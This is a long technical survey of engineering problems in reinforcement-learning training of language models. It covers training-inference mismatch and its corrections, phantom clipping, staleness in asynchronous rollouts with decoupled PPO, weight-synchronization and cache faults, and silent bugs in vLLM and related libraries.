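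The failures in *When Speed Kills Stability*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), came from a harder setting, in which Qwen3-14B-Base solved problems over several turns using tools. They ran GRPO with 64 prompts and 16 answers per prompt at each step, and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Of the four runs, some made one update per batch and the others made four. All of them learned steadily for a while before the gradient norm exploded and the reward collapsed. The standard fixes for unstable training made no difference. Since even the runs with one update per batch failed, Liu and colleagues suspected the engines rather than the algorithm.

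Neither investigation could rule out other causes completely, because neither had a run without any mismatch to compare with.

### Correcting the objective

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's PPO term by the mismatch ratio, up to a limit $C$:

$$\min(w_t, C)\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ c_t A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t = p_t^{\text{new}}/p_t$, and $c_t$ is its clipped version. Li, in the verl documentation, gives 1.5 to 5 as typical limits. A token that the generation engine samples too often has a ratio below 1, so it gets less weight. *CoScale-RL* (2026) used this correction and found that instability came mainly from penalizing wrong tokens that vLLM had sampled too often. The correction reduces the weight of these tokens.

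The limit keeps the gradient from exploding but introduces a bias. For example, a token with $p_t = 0.5$ and $q_t = 0.1$ should have a weight of 5. With $C = 2$, the weight is only 2, so the token counts as if the policy produced it 20% of the time instead of 50%.

Another bias remains even without a limit, because a token's weight doesn't correct for how often the preceding text occurs. Suppose the generation engine starts 60% of answers with "Let", while the training engine would start 50% that way. The weight on "Let" is 0.83, which is right for that token, but every later token in those answers counts 20% too much. According to Li, this bias can grow with the square of the answer's length.

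To remove it, the pipeline can give every token in the answer the ratio for the whole answer, again with a limit:

$$\min\Big(\prod_t w_t,\ C\Big)$$

The uncapped product is unbiased, but Li and Liu (2025) show that its variance can grow like $(1 + \chi^2)^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2$ is the largest variance of a single token's ratio. With $\chi^2 = 0.001$ and 10,000 tokens, that factor is about 22,000. The verl documentation also lists the capped version as unbiased, which is true only if no answer reaches the cap.

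Uneven weights also waste data. SWIFT's *training inference mismatch* measures this with the effective sample size:

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

It equals 1 if all the weights are the same. For four answers with weights 1, 1, 1 and 5, it is 0.57, so the four answers carry about as much information as 2.3 equally weighted ones.

Some pipelines reject answers instead of capping their weights. The simplest rule sets the loss to zero for any answer whose ratio exceeds $C$. This makes sense when answers with extreme ratios are probably garbage, but it discards long answers far more often than short ones. With a steady gap of 0.001 per token and a limit of 2, the rule rejects every answer longer than 693 tokens, so the policy learns only from short ones, a problem Li calls the length trap.

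Taking the geometric mean over the $n$ tokens removes the dependence on length:

$$0.999 \le \Big(\prod_t w_t\Big)^{1/n} \le 1.001$$

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu et al.) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted this filter. The filter's weakness is that gaps in opposite directions cancel. If half the tokens in an answer have a log-ratio of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the geometric mean is exactly 1, and the answer passes. Averaging the $k_3$ estimator, $w_t - 1 - \log w_t$, over the answer avoids this problem because the estimator is never negative. In the example, the average is 0.13, which is above the usual limit of 0.001 to 0.01.

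All of these corrections are easy to misapply. If the PPO ratio already has $q_t$ in its denominator, multiplying by $w_t$ corrects for the mismatch twice. verl also has a mode without PPO clipping, in which the loss is the advantage times $w \log \pi_\theta$ and $w$ depends on the current policy. The code must treat $w$ as a constant. If it differentiates through $w$, the gradient becomes $w(1 + \log \pi_\theta)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The factor in brackets is negative for any token with a probability below 37%, so training would make such tokens less likely when they led to success.

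### Phantom clipping

A failure in TRL shows why recording the generation engine's probabilities isn't enough by itself. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test of a new version of GRPO, in which generation and training overlap, on the easiest task the developers could find. The reward was minus the number of tokens in the answer, so the best policy produces the EOS token immediately. The developers expected Qwen3-0.6B to learn this within a handful of steps, but with the default settings it hadn't learned it after 100.

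| Weights in training | Arithmetic in training | vLLM | Learning rate | Learned to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| float32 | float32 | bfloat16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| float32 | float32 | float32 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| float32 | float32 | bfloat16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
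| float16 | float16 | float16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |

The second row, which was the default, used more precise training arithmetic than the first and therefore no longer matched vLLM. TRL's standard, non-overlapping GRPO trainer failed in the same way, so the overlap wasn't the cause.

To find the cause, Hugging Face ran an extra bfloat16 pass through the training engine at every step and split the log of the importance ratio into two parts. One part was the change in the policy since sampling, computed in bfloat16. The other was the difference between the float32 and bfloat16 log-probabilities under the current weights. This precision gap averaged 0.076 in absolute value and was about 50 times larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

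A token whose precision gap is 0.25 has a ratio of 1.28, even though the policy hasn't changed. If its advantage is positive, PPO treats the token as already 28% more likely and sets its gradient to zero. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. At step 3, clipping affected 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1.0% in the run with matched precision. At step 5, the precision gap alone pushed 17.2% of tokens outside the clipping limits, while real changes in the policy pushed out 0.4%.

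Three experiments on the failing configuration support this explanation. The policy learned when the developers fixed every ratio at 1, and when they computed the ratios from the extra bfloat16 pass. It also learned when they left the gap in the ratio but raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 10, so that clipping almost never happened. In that run, the final answers averaged between 23 and 44 tokens, compared with 92 to 118 in the failing run. The policy could therefore learn despite the distorted ratios, and the original run failed because clipping removed gradients.

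In the fifth row of the report's table, training fails even though everything is in bfloat16, which contradicts the report's claim that training fails exactly when the precisions differ and the learning rate is low. This failure comes from storing the weights in bfloat16. Adam moves each weight by about $10^{-6}$ per step, but bfloat16 values near 1 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding erases every change. Float32 weights can accumulate these changes until they are large enough to show up in vLLM's bfloat16 copy.

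These experiments show cause and effect unusually clearly, but they cover only one small model on an artificial task. They also test only the effect of precision, since both passes used the training engine's kernels. The mechanism applies more widely, though. Yao and colleagues likewise objected to using vLLM's probabilities in PPO's ratio because clipping may cut off tokens before the policy has moved.

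### Removing the mismatch at its source

Matching the number formats is the easiest fix. Hugging Face recommends float16 in both engines where hardware and software allow it, and otherwise bfloat16 arithmetic with float32 weights in the training engine. Raising the precision of one part can help if it brings the engines' results closer together, as the float32 last layer did in vLLM, but it can also widen the mismatch, as it did in the TRL case.

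Float16 and bfloat16 both take 16 bits, but float16 has three more bits of precision. Near 20, its values are 0.016 apart instead of 0.125. *FP8-RL* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with finding that using float16 in both engines substantially reduces the mismatch. The switch should have little effect on speed, but float16 has a smaller range. It can't represent numbers above 65,504, and very small gradients round to zero, so the training code usually has to scale the loss up before computing gradients and scale the gradients back down afterwards.

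*FP8-RL* describes Rollout Routing Replay as a way to align routing in mixture-of-experts models. The method records which experts the generation engine chose for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. This prevents the large numerical differences caused by choosing different experts, but rounding differences inside each expert remain.

Some developers knowingly widen the gap by using 8-bit arithmetic to speed up generation, which took about 70% of the training time in the 32B run of Yao and colleagues. 8-bit generation made the results worse without a correction, but with truncated importance sampling it matched 16-bit generation that used the same correction. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that combining 8-bit generation with bfloat16 training produces a larger gap in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using the 8-bit format in both engines removed the part of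 the gap that came from the lower precision and made training faster and more stable.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch changes with the model's current weights and that smaller updates keep it down, so it recommends lowering the learning rate during training. If this is right, measuring the mismatch only at the start of a run can miss later growth.

The most thorough fix is to make the two engines produce bitwise identical results. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams checked every kernel in the model's forward pass, used vLLM's kernels in the training engine and wrote the matching gradient code for them. These kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When the teams trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K for 100 steps, the KL divergence between the engines was exactly zero throughout, and the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps than with ordinary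 kernels.

The exact run took 2.4 times as long. This was an early version, and neither engine used PyTorch's compiler, which would normally speed them up. The exact match also depended on two separate copies of the model code, and according to vLLM's developers, any small change to either copy would break it.

Splitting the model across GPUs changes the order of addition, which makes it harder for the two engines to match exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this with kernels that add partial results in a fixed tree-shaped order. With Qwen3-8B split across four GPUs in vLLM and not split in FSDP, the two engines computed identical probabilities for every token. Training on GSM8K also converged faster and reached higher rewards.

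### What a zero-mismatch baseline isolated

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* ran a controlled experiment with an exact generation engine, VeXact, which shares its model code with FSDP and uses kernels that always add in the same order. It compared training with VeXact to training with vLLM. Only the mismatch differs between the two, so any difference in outcome should come from it.

The researchers first used plain policy-gradient training, with one update per batch and no clipping. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on the DAPO mathematics problems with 64 GPUs. The vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. A 1.7B model without experts showed the same pattern, so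 the problem can occur without expert routing.

With GRPO, four updates per batch and the 1.7B model, the two usual ways of getting the old log-probabilities failed differently:

| Engine and source of old log-probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, training engine recomputes them | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, near zero after step 1,665 |
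| vLLM, generation engine's values used directly | Fell to about 0.4 and stayed there |

VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds and with a Llama model.

In the recomputed run, the KL between the current and old policies looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. Both sets of log-probabilities came from the training engine, so that KL could not include the mismatch. The KL between the generation and training engines does include it, so it is the one to log. According to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), verl estimates this KL at every step by averaging $\log q_t - \log p_t$ over the sampled tokens. verl also logs the variance of the mismatch ratio, which is more sensitive to a few extreme tokens.

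According to the paper, recomputing token probabilities in the training engine fails because the loss then leaves out the probabilities the sampler used. The error was larger for tokens with negative advantages. Using the generation engine's probabilities directly corrects the denominator of the probability ratio, but the pipeline still computes gradients through the training engine, so an update can raise a token's probability there without raising it in the generation engine.

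To test this, the researchers checked whether each update in the first ten steps of a GSM8K run moved its tokens' probabilities in the direction of their advantages. With vLLM, 17.3% of the tokens' probabilities moved the wrong way. With VeXact none did, which is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can easily affect another.

The researchers used the VeXact curve as the target for comparing corrections. Truncated importance sampling with a limit of 2, combined with rejecting whole answers, came closest. Rejection worked better with the mismatch ratio $p_t/q_t$ than with the full ratio, which also includes legitimate changes in the policy. Using $k_1$ or $k_3$ for the rejection score made little difference.

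This success is hard to reconcile with the explanation for the failed run that used vLLM's probabilities directly. Weighting doesn't change which engine the gradients come from, so if the source of the gradients were the main problem, the correction shouldn't have come so close. Perhaps rejection removes most of the answers in which the engines respond differently to an update.

The published settings are also easy to misapply. The printed formula sums the rejection score over all tokens and has a threshold of 0.001, but the verl documentation gives 0.001 to 0.01 as the range for an average over tokens. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and a log-probability gap of 0.01 at each one, its total $k_3$ is about 0.05, which fails the 0.001 threshold, while its average is about 0.00005, which passes.

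The paper gives the best evidence that mismatch alone can make a training run fail. However, its experiments used only mathematics problems, and it doesn't report how much slower VeXact is than vLLM.

### Correcting the objective or fixing the engine

Corrections add much less overhead than exact engines. They need only the recorded probabilities and at most one extra pass through the training engine, which many pipelines already make. In the VeXact experiments, a good combination of corrections recovered most of the benefit of exact engines. Corrections can also handle the gap that comes from old weights when generation and training overlap, which exact engines can't remove.

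However, corrections act only on answers the engine has already generated, and they discard some of the training signal in those answers. They also require someone to choose thresholds. Without an exact run for comparison, that person can judge the thresholds only by the reward, which may look normal for hundreds of steps before training collapses. *Beyond Precision* warns that masking and clipping can themselves lead to collapse in long runs.

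A correction for the mismatch can also hide an ordinary bug. For example, if the training engine omits the sampling temperature, truncated importance sampling would handle the resulting ratios like numerical noise, and training would continue. If the two engines are meant to produce identical probabilities, a ratio that differs from 1 by even 0.001 before the first update points to a bug. A software upgrade can also introduce a mismatch, as moving from vLLM's V0 engine to V1 can.

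Matching the number formats and logging the KL between the engines is worthwhile in every run because both add almost no overhead. These steps may be enough for short runs on easy tasks, where Yao and colleagues found little effect. Truncated importance sampling and rejection are worth adding for long answers, mixture-of-experts models or 8-bit generation.

A slowdown of 2.4 times is hard to accept for a large production run, but easier to justify for a smaller comparison run that sets the thresholds, or for an experiment whose conclusion depends on why the reward fell. The comparison has to run long enough to reveal a failure, because the uncorrected mixture-of-experts run was still improving at step 280.

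## Asynchronous rollouts and weight synchronization

Two engines that match bit for bit still give different probabilities if one uses older weights. Many developers accept this mismatch because generating and training at the same time keeps more GPUs busy.

### Why the longest rollouts hold up the rest

A synchronous pipeline samples a batch, waits for every rollout to finish, and then trains. In an example from the slides for *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, most prompts in a batch take ten minutes and one takes two hours, so GPUs that finish early are idle for 110 of the 120 minutes.

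GPUs become less efficient even before they run out of work. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) measured a 7B model on one H100 and found that throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of answers in progress, up to about 128. As the short answers finish, the batch shrinks and each remaining token takes more GPU time. Adding GPUs helps little, because each GPU then has fewer answers to generate at once.

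The same wait slows training. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang et al., 2026) trained models on software tasks with up to 300 turns, using four GPUs to generate rollouts and four to train. In the synchronous version, the training GPUs were idle for 49.5% of each step.

### Three designs and a timeline

Suppose separate GPUs generate and train, the slowest rollout takes 300 seconds, and a training step takes 60 seconds.

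- A synchronous pipeline needs 360 seconds per cycle, and its training GPUs are idle for 83% of that time.
- A one-step-behind pipeline generates the next batch while it trains on the previous one. The cycle takes 300 seconds, so the saving is only 17%. It would approach 50% if both stages took equally long.
- A fully asynchronous pipeline doesn't wait for whole batches. It replaces each finished rollout with a new prompt, and it trains as soon as enough finished rollouts are available. If generation completes a batch's worth every 60 seconds, the pipeline can update the weights every 60 seconds.

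In the last design, new weights arrive while long rollouts are still in progress. Some pipelines use in-flight weight updates, in which the generation engine pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues the same answers. A 300-second rollout that starts just after an update then contains text from five versions of the policy. If the trainer uses it immediately at 300 seconds, when version 5 is ready, the tokens have these ages:

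| Time of generation | Weights | Updates behind at training |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60 s | Version 0 | 5 |
| 60–120 s | Version 1 | 4 |
| 120–180 s | Version 2 | 3 |
| 180–240 s | Version 3 | 2 |
| 240–300 s | Version 4 | 1 |

A rollout that starts halfway between two updates spans six versions, and any time in the queue before training makes it older still.

*RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also describes a semi-synchronous design, in which the training GPUs switch to generation when they would otherwise wait. This reduces the GPU time wasted when the GPUs are split badly between training and generation.

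### Staleness and its limits

Staleness is the number of weight updates between the model version that generated a rollout and the version trained on it. Piché and colleagues calculate the maximum staleness for in-flight updates by dividing the longest generation time by the time per training step and rounding up, which gives 5 in the timeline. Adding more training GPUs shortens the steps and therefore increases staleness.

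Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, limit staleness by refusing to start new rollouts too early. If $N$ is the number of rollouts started so far, including the one about to start, $B$ the batch size, $i$ the current version and $\eta$ the chosen limit, the system requires

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

With batches of 512 rollouts, a current version of 10 and a limit of 4, $N$ can be at most 7,680. The trainer has already used 5,120 rollouts, so up to 2,560 can be in progress or waiting. The last of these will go into the batch that updates version 14, four versions after the rollout began. The limit holds because the trainer takes older rollouts first. A very low limit brings back the original problem, since one slow rollout can stop new ones from starting.

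Staleness figures from different systems aren't directly comparable. In AReaL, $\eta$ counts training steps, each of which makes several minibatch updates, whereas PipelineRL measures staleness in single optimizer steps. By PipelineRL's measure, synchronous pipelines can also have stale data, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in its later minibatches.

The maximum lag can also overstate how stale the whole batch is, because only the opening tokens of very long rollouts reach it, and tokens generated just before training are nearly current. Some tokens in the PipelineRL run were more than 50,000 samples behind, or about 49 updates at a batch size of 1,024. Yet the effective sample size was similar to that of a synchronous run with eight updates per batch, where no token is more than seven updates old.

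### Decoupled PPO

Standard PPO uses the sampling policy both to correct for the difference between the sampled data and the current policy and to set the centre of the clipping range. When the data is stale, the range is wrongly centred on an outdated policy.

Suppose an older version of the policy sampled a token with probability 0.10, and the current policy gives it 0.15 when the token's training step begins. The importance ratio is then already 1.5. If the advantage is positive and the upper clipping limit is 1.2, clipping removes the token's gradient before the step has updated the policy, much like the phantom clipping in TRL.

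Decoupled PPO avoids this by using three policies:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_t^{\text{prox}}}{p_t^{\text{behav}}}\,\min\big(u_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $p_t^{\text{behav}}$ is the token's probability under the policy that sampled it, $p_t^{\text{prox}}$ is its probability under the proximal policy, a recent policy that anchors the clipping, and $p_t^{\text{new}}$ is its probability under the policy being updated. In the example, the first factor is 1.5 and $u_t$ starts at 1, so the token contributes a gradient with a weight of 1.5. Clipping removes this gradient only when the token's probability reaches 0.18.

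The first factor has no upper limit here, but a pipeline can cap it with truncated importance sampling. Li traces the three-policy idea to Hilton and colleagues (2021), who wanted PPO to behave the same way at different batch sizes. Their anchor was a moving average of past weights. Fu and colleagues considered that too resource-intensive for large models, so AReaL's anchor is the weights from just before each training step, and it recomputes the log-probabilities when the batch arrives.

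The objective also works for rollouts that span several policy versions. Fu and colleagues prove that such a rollout is equivalent to one sampled from a single policy that uses version 0 for the first stretch of tokens, version 1 for the next, and so on. The pipeline must therefore store each token's log-probability when it samples the token, rather than just one version number for the whole rollout.

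### The missing old log-probabilities

Engine mismatch complicates the first factor. Suppose the generation engine gave a token a probability of 0.100. The training engine would have given it 0.101 under the same weights, and now gives it 0.150 after further updates. The engines differ by only 1%, but the pipeline can only compute the ratio of 0.150 to 0.100, which is 1.5. A filter meant to remove tokens with a large engine mismatch would discard this one because training has changed the policy.

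Separating the two effects requires the 0.101, which is usually no longer available because the training engine has overwritten the weights that would produce it. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, say that verl, ROLL and slime all leave this problem unsolved. They describe three ways to get the exact value:

- The pipeline can save a snapshot of every recent version and reload the one that generated each token. This takes memory, and the rollout in the timeline would need five snapshots.
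- A separate model can compute the old log-probabilities while training continues, which takes GPUs away from other work.
- Before each update, the pipeline can interrupt generation and compute log-probabilities for the unfinished rollouts with the outgoing weights. This needs no old snapshots but stalls generation.

An approach that needs fewer resources uses an anchor halfway between the sampling and current policies. Guan and colleagues show that this only changes the clipping limits. If the anchor's probability is the geometric mean of the other two, then $u_t$ is the square root of the full ratio, so limiting $u_t$ to 1.2 is the same as limiting the full ratio to 1.44. They prefer a moving average of the weights, which is a real policy but only approximates the missing one.

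### Measured speed and quality

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with a synchronous version of the same software. AReaL trained a 1.5B model in 14.8 hours instead of 41.0, which is 2.77 times as fast, and the model scored 42.2% on AIME 2024 against 42.0%. For a 32B model trained on programming, the time fell from 51.1 to 31.1 hours, and the scores were 61.0% and 61.2%. AReaL had a smaller advantage over verl, a more optimized synchronous package, training the 1.5B model 2.3 times as fast and the 32B model 1.5 times as fast.

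They also varied the staleness limit for the 1.5B model. The synchronous run scored 42.0% on AIME 2024, and the asynchronous ones scored:

| Maximum staleness | Standard PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Decoupled PPO did better than standard PPO at every setting and lost about one point at a staleness of 8. Standard PPO's scores are too irregular to support a precise threshold. Its score at a staleness of 4 is lower than its score with no limit, and lower than the model's 29.3% before training. Each figure comes from one run with the same random seed, so the safest reading is that standard PPO becomes unreliable somewhere above a staleness of 2. The loss also depends on the benchmark. On MATH 500, which is easier, decoupled PPO with no staleness limit scored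 88.1%, only 1.1 points below the synchronous run.

The PipelineRL experiments used 128 H100 GPUs to train Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 optimizer steps. The asynchronous run reached the same rewards about twice as fast as a synchronous run that made 32 updates per batch. Synchronous training diverged with 64 updates per batch. Per sample, PipelineRL learned as well as the synchronous runs with 8 or 16 updates per batch, so the speedup came from processing more samples per hour. The size of the speedup is approximate because Piché and colleagues estimated the synchronous throughput from smaller measurements and never ran an optimized synchronous system on all 128 GPUs.

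*ThunderSync* questions whether staleness is necessary for this speed. GRPO can't compute an advantage until the whole group has finished, but it can compute most of the gradient earlier. Let $H_i$ be the gradient of answer $i$'s summed log-probabilities, with each token weighted for length. The group's contribution is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i H_i - \bar r \sum_i H_i}{G\,(\mathrm{std} + \epsilon)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. The training engine computes $H_i$ when answer $i$ gets its reward, adds it to two running sums, and combines the sums when the last reward arrives. The weights stay fixed until then, so the update is the same as in synchronous training.

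With Qwen-3.8-27B, rollouts and checking took 650 seconds per step. Synchronous training took another 646 seconds, while ThunderSync took another 20.5. Overall, ThunderSync was 1.91 times as fast as synchronous training, compared with 1.89 for a one-step-behind pipeline and 1.90 for a fully asynchronous one. At 128 GPU-hours, with three attempts allowed per task, ThunderSync's policy solved 2.47 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, than the one-step-behind policy.

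AReaL's results with decoupled PPO showed no drop in performance at a staleness of 1. The ThunderSync tasks are much longer, which may make old data more harmful, but the one-step-behind baseline also ran on verl's own pipeline, so staleness may not explain the whole gap. ThunderSync can be at most twice as fast as synchronous training on the same GPUs, and it approaches that limit only when generation and training take similar amounts of time. It also still waits for the slowest rollout before each update. Removing staleness is still attractive for experiments that compare training algorithms, because it rules out the age of the data as a cause of the result.

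### Weight synchronization, step by step

After an update, the pipeline pauses generation, gathers the new weights, converts them to the generation engine's format, loads them, clears caches and resumes. If something goes wrong between pausing and resuming, the model usually still generates fluent text, but from the wrong weights.

**Pausing.** The engine has to stop before its weights change. Otherwise one token's computation could use old weights in the early layers and new ones in the later layers. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues) describes a deadlock that could occur during this step when several engines share a large mixture-of-experts model. One engine had started computing a token and was waiting for the others to join, while another was already waiting for the weight transfer, which needed the first engine.

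The run stops making progress, which is at least a visible symptom. Such problems are common. Chen and colleagues searched the issue pages of verl, ROLL, OpenRLHF and slime by keyword and found 91 reports of hanging jobs and 227 of timeouts among 2,838 issues.

FSDP shards each tensor across GPUs, so the pipeline has to assemble full tensors before sending them to the generation engine. If the pipeline omits a tensor, the engine keeps that tensor's old values. Importance ratios computed with the engine's probabilities then move away from 1 on the first update after sampling, and they tend to move further as the omitted tensor becomes more out of date.

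A thread on Ray's forum, *Actor weights don't seem to propagate from the Learner to the EnvRunner*, shows the extreme case, in which none of the new weights reached the sampler. The task was small and didn't involve a language model. After an update, the trainer's scores for the three possible actions were 0.11, −0.33 and 0.39, while the sampler's had barely changed, at 0.17, 0.08 and 0.18.

The training and generation engines often organize the same weights differently, so the pipeline renames and rearranges them during synchronization. For example, a training engine may store an attention layer's query, key and value matrices separately, while the generation engine joins them into one. The pipeline also converts number formats, such as float32 to bfloat16.

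Tied embeddings are easy to miss when synchronizing weights. Many small models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, and PyTorch's `named_parameters()` lists a shared tensor only once. If the generation engine keeps two copies and the pipeline updates only the input copy, the engine continues to score output tokens with the starting model's matrix. Its token probabilities then increasingly differ from the trainer's at nearly every position, including the first token of an answer.

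Weight synchronization can fail more completely with adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. The pipeline must either send the sum or load the adapter separately. If it sends only $W$ after each update, all rollouts come from the starting model and the reward curve stays flat, even though the policy in the training engine is changing. A saved checkpoint may therefore behave very differently from the rollouts in the log.

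Like numerical mismatch, these copying faults don't show up in PPO's ratio if the training engine recomputes the old log-probabilities, but they do show up in the KL divergence between the engines.

Pipelines often send a large model's new weights to the generation engines in pieces, and an engine that resumes before all the pieces arrive holds a mixture of two versions. A crash can also leave the trainer and the engines with different versions. Suppose the trainer saves its weights every ten steps and crashes at step 27. It restarts from step 20, while the engines still generate rollouts with the weights from step 27. Chen and colleagues warn that this affects the training results and recommend saving at every step, with each save blocking the trainer for less than five seconds.

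**Clearing caches.** To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, a generation engine stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache. After an in-flight weight update, the cache for an unfinished answer still contains results from the old weights. AReaL discards the cache and recomputes it with the new weights. PipelineRL keeps it to save time, so the engine continues the answer using new weights with old keys and values.

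Piché and colleagues compared keeping the old cache with recomputing it, for answers of up to 2,048 tokens and a maximum staleness of 32. At three points in training, keeping the old cache moved the sampled distribution only slightly further from the current policy than recomputing did. The probabilities recorded for the sampled tokens remain correct because they come from the distributions the engine sampled from. But recomputing the old log-probabilities with saved weights would give slightly different values, because no single snapshot of the weights can reproduce the recorded ones in an ordinary forward pass.

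Prefix caches, which reuse stored results across requests that begin with the same text, carry a larger risk than the cache for an unfinished answer, which lasts only as long as the answer. A system prompt that starts every request can stay in the prefix cache through hundreds of weight updates. vLLM's *async rl* explains that the labels used to look up cached blocks don't depend on the weights, so the engine can't tell from a label that a block was computed with old weights.

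A pull request to vLLM describes a "silent stale-cache correctness hole" in which a user could ask the engine to clear its cache after a weight update, but the engine cleared only its local cache and left blocks from the previous policy in an external store. The likely symptom is a gap between recorded and recomputed log-probabilities that appears only in rollouts that reused a prefix and disappears when the user turns prefix caching off. *vLLM V0 to V1* warns of the same risk with in-flight updates.

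verl's *Rollout KV Cache Offload via Mooncake-Store* says that verl clears both caches at every update, but it requires vLLM 0.22 or newer because older versions may leave stale entries behind. PSRL's *KV Cache Management* documents an alternative, which labels each entry with its model version so that the engine skips old ones.

After the engine resumes, the pipeline has to store each token's log-probability with the version of the weights that sampled it. If it instead recomputes everything under the current weights and uses the results as the old log-probabilities, the ratio starts at 1 however old the data is. The pipeline then trains on stale rollouts as if they were fresh. The ratio and the clipped fraction look normal while learning slows or becomes unstable, and the problem worsens as the staleness limit rises. AReaL also recomputes log-probabilities after resuming, but it keeps the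 sampling log-probabilities for the first factor of its objective.

### What vLLM's native interface standardizes

Developers of RL packages used to write their own code for sending weights to vLLM, and much of it did the same thing. vLLM's native interface replaces it with four calls:

1. `init_weight_transfer_engine` connects the trainer and the generation engines once, before training.
2. `start_weight_update` prepares the engines to receive weights.
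3. `update_weights` transfers all or some of the tensors, and the pipeline can call it repeatedly to send a model in pieces.
4. `finish_weight_update` runs any remaining processing, such as converting the weights to 8-bit format.

The interface supports transfer between separate GPUs and within one GPU, and developers can add other methods. It also standardizes pausing, during which the engine can abort unfinished requests, wait for them to finish, or keep them and continue after the update. Waiting rules out in-flight updates, and aborting leaves the client to retry. To prevent the deadlock, an engine that receives a pause request stops scheduling its own work but keeps joining the other engines' computations until all of them are ready to stop together.

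None of this guarantees that the pipeline sends the right tensors. Partial transfers are valid, so the interface can't treat a missing tensor as an error. The published example sends the output of `named_parameters()`, which lists tied embeddings once and omits buffers, which are values that PyTorch stores with a model but doesn't train with gradients. For a LoRA model, the same call returns the base and adapter matrices separately.

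The example also supplies the list of names separately from the tensors. If the two are in different orders, a value matrix could be loaded in place of a key matrix of the same shape, although garbled text would probably make the error obvious quickly. Clearing caches is a separate choice when pausing. The four calls also don't record which version of the weights sampled each token.

Hao and colleagues report that the Prime-RL team trained GLM-5.1 on mathematics, using 128 GPUs for generation and 128 for training. Over more than 100 steps, the reward rose and the KL between the engines stayed stable. A forgotten tensor or an unmerged adapter would probably have made the KL grow, so this is good evidence that the weight transfer worked for this model. Users of other models still have to check their own list of tensors.

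## How a fault in a running pipeline is found

When the KL divergence between the engines grows, an engineer knows that something is wrong but not which part of the pipeline caused it. A forgotten tensor, a stale cache and a changed default setting can all produce the same curve, so the engineer has to find the fault by elimination.

### How often library bugs are silent

*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 313 bug fixes that developers made in 2024 to vLLM and to Hugging Face Transformers, a library of model code that many training pipelines build on. Of these bugs, 169 caused crashes and 120 (38%) let the program finish with wrong results. The real share of such silent bugs is probably higher, because the sample includes only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed.

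The libraries' own tests catch few bugs of either kind. In Transformers, the tests caught 14 of 230 bugs at the time developers introduced them. The researchers worked out why the tests missed 139 of the bugs. In 45 cases no test ran the faulty function, and in 58 the tests ran it but never triggered the bug. In the other 36, the tests ran the faulty lines and passed despite the wrong result. vLLM's tests often treat the output of Transformers as the correct answer, so vLLM can inherit an error from Transformers and still pass.

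*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which split models across GPUs. Nearly every type of cause could lead to any of the common symptoms, so the symptom is of little help in locating the fault. The fixes were often small, with 48% changing no more than ten lines.

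Generation engines have the same problem. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. About 31% came from the engine's own logic, about a quarter each from model code and GPU kernels, and 19% from rounding alone. They describe a vLLM bug that cut Gemma 3's accuracy on a commonsense benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before finding that vLLM was misusing sliding-window attention, in which a layer uses only recent text.

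### The order of the checks

A suspected fault is worth confirming before searching for its cause. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. If about half the answers are correct, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500. A five-point drop on the smaller set could easily be chance.

If the drop is real, a good order is:

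1. Compare the two engines' log-probabilities before any update.
2. Train on a tiny task with a known best answer.
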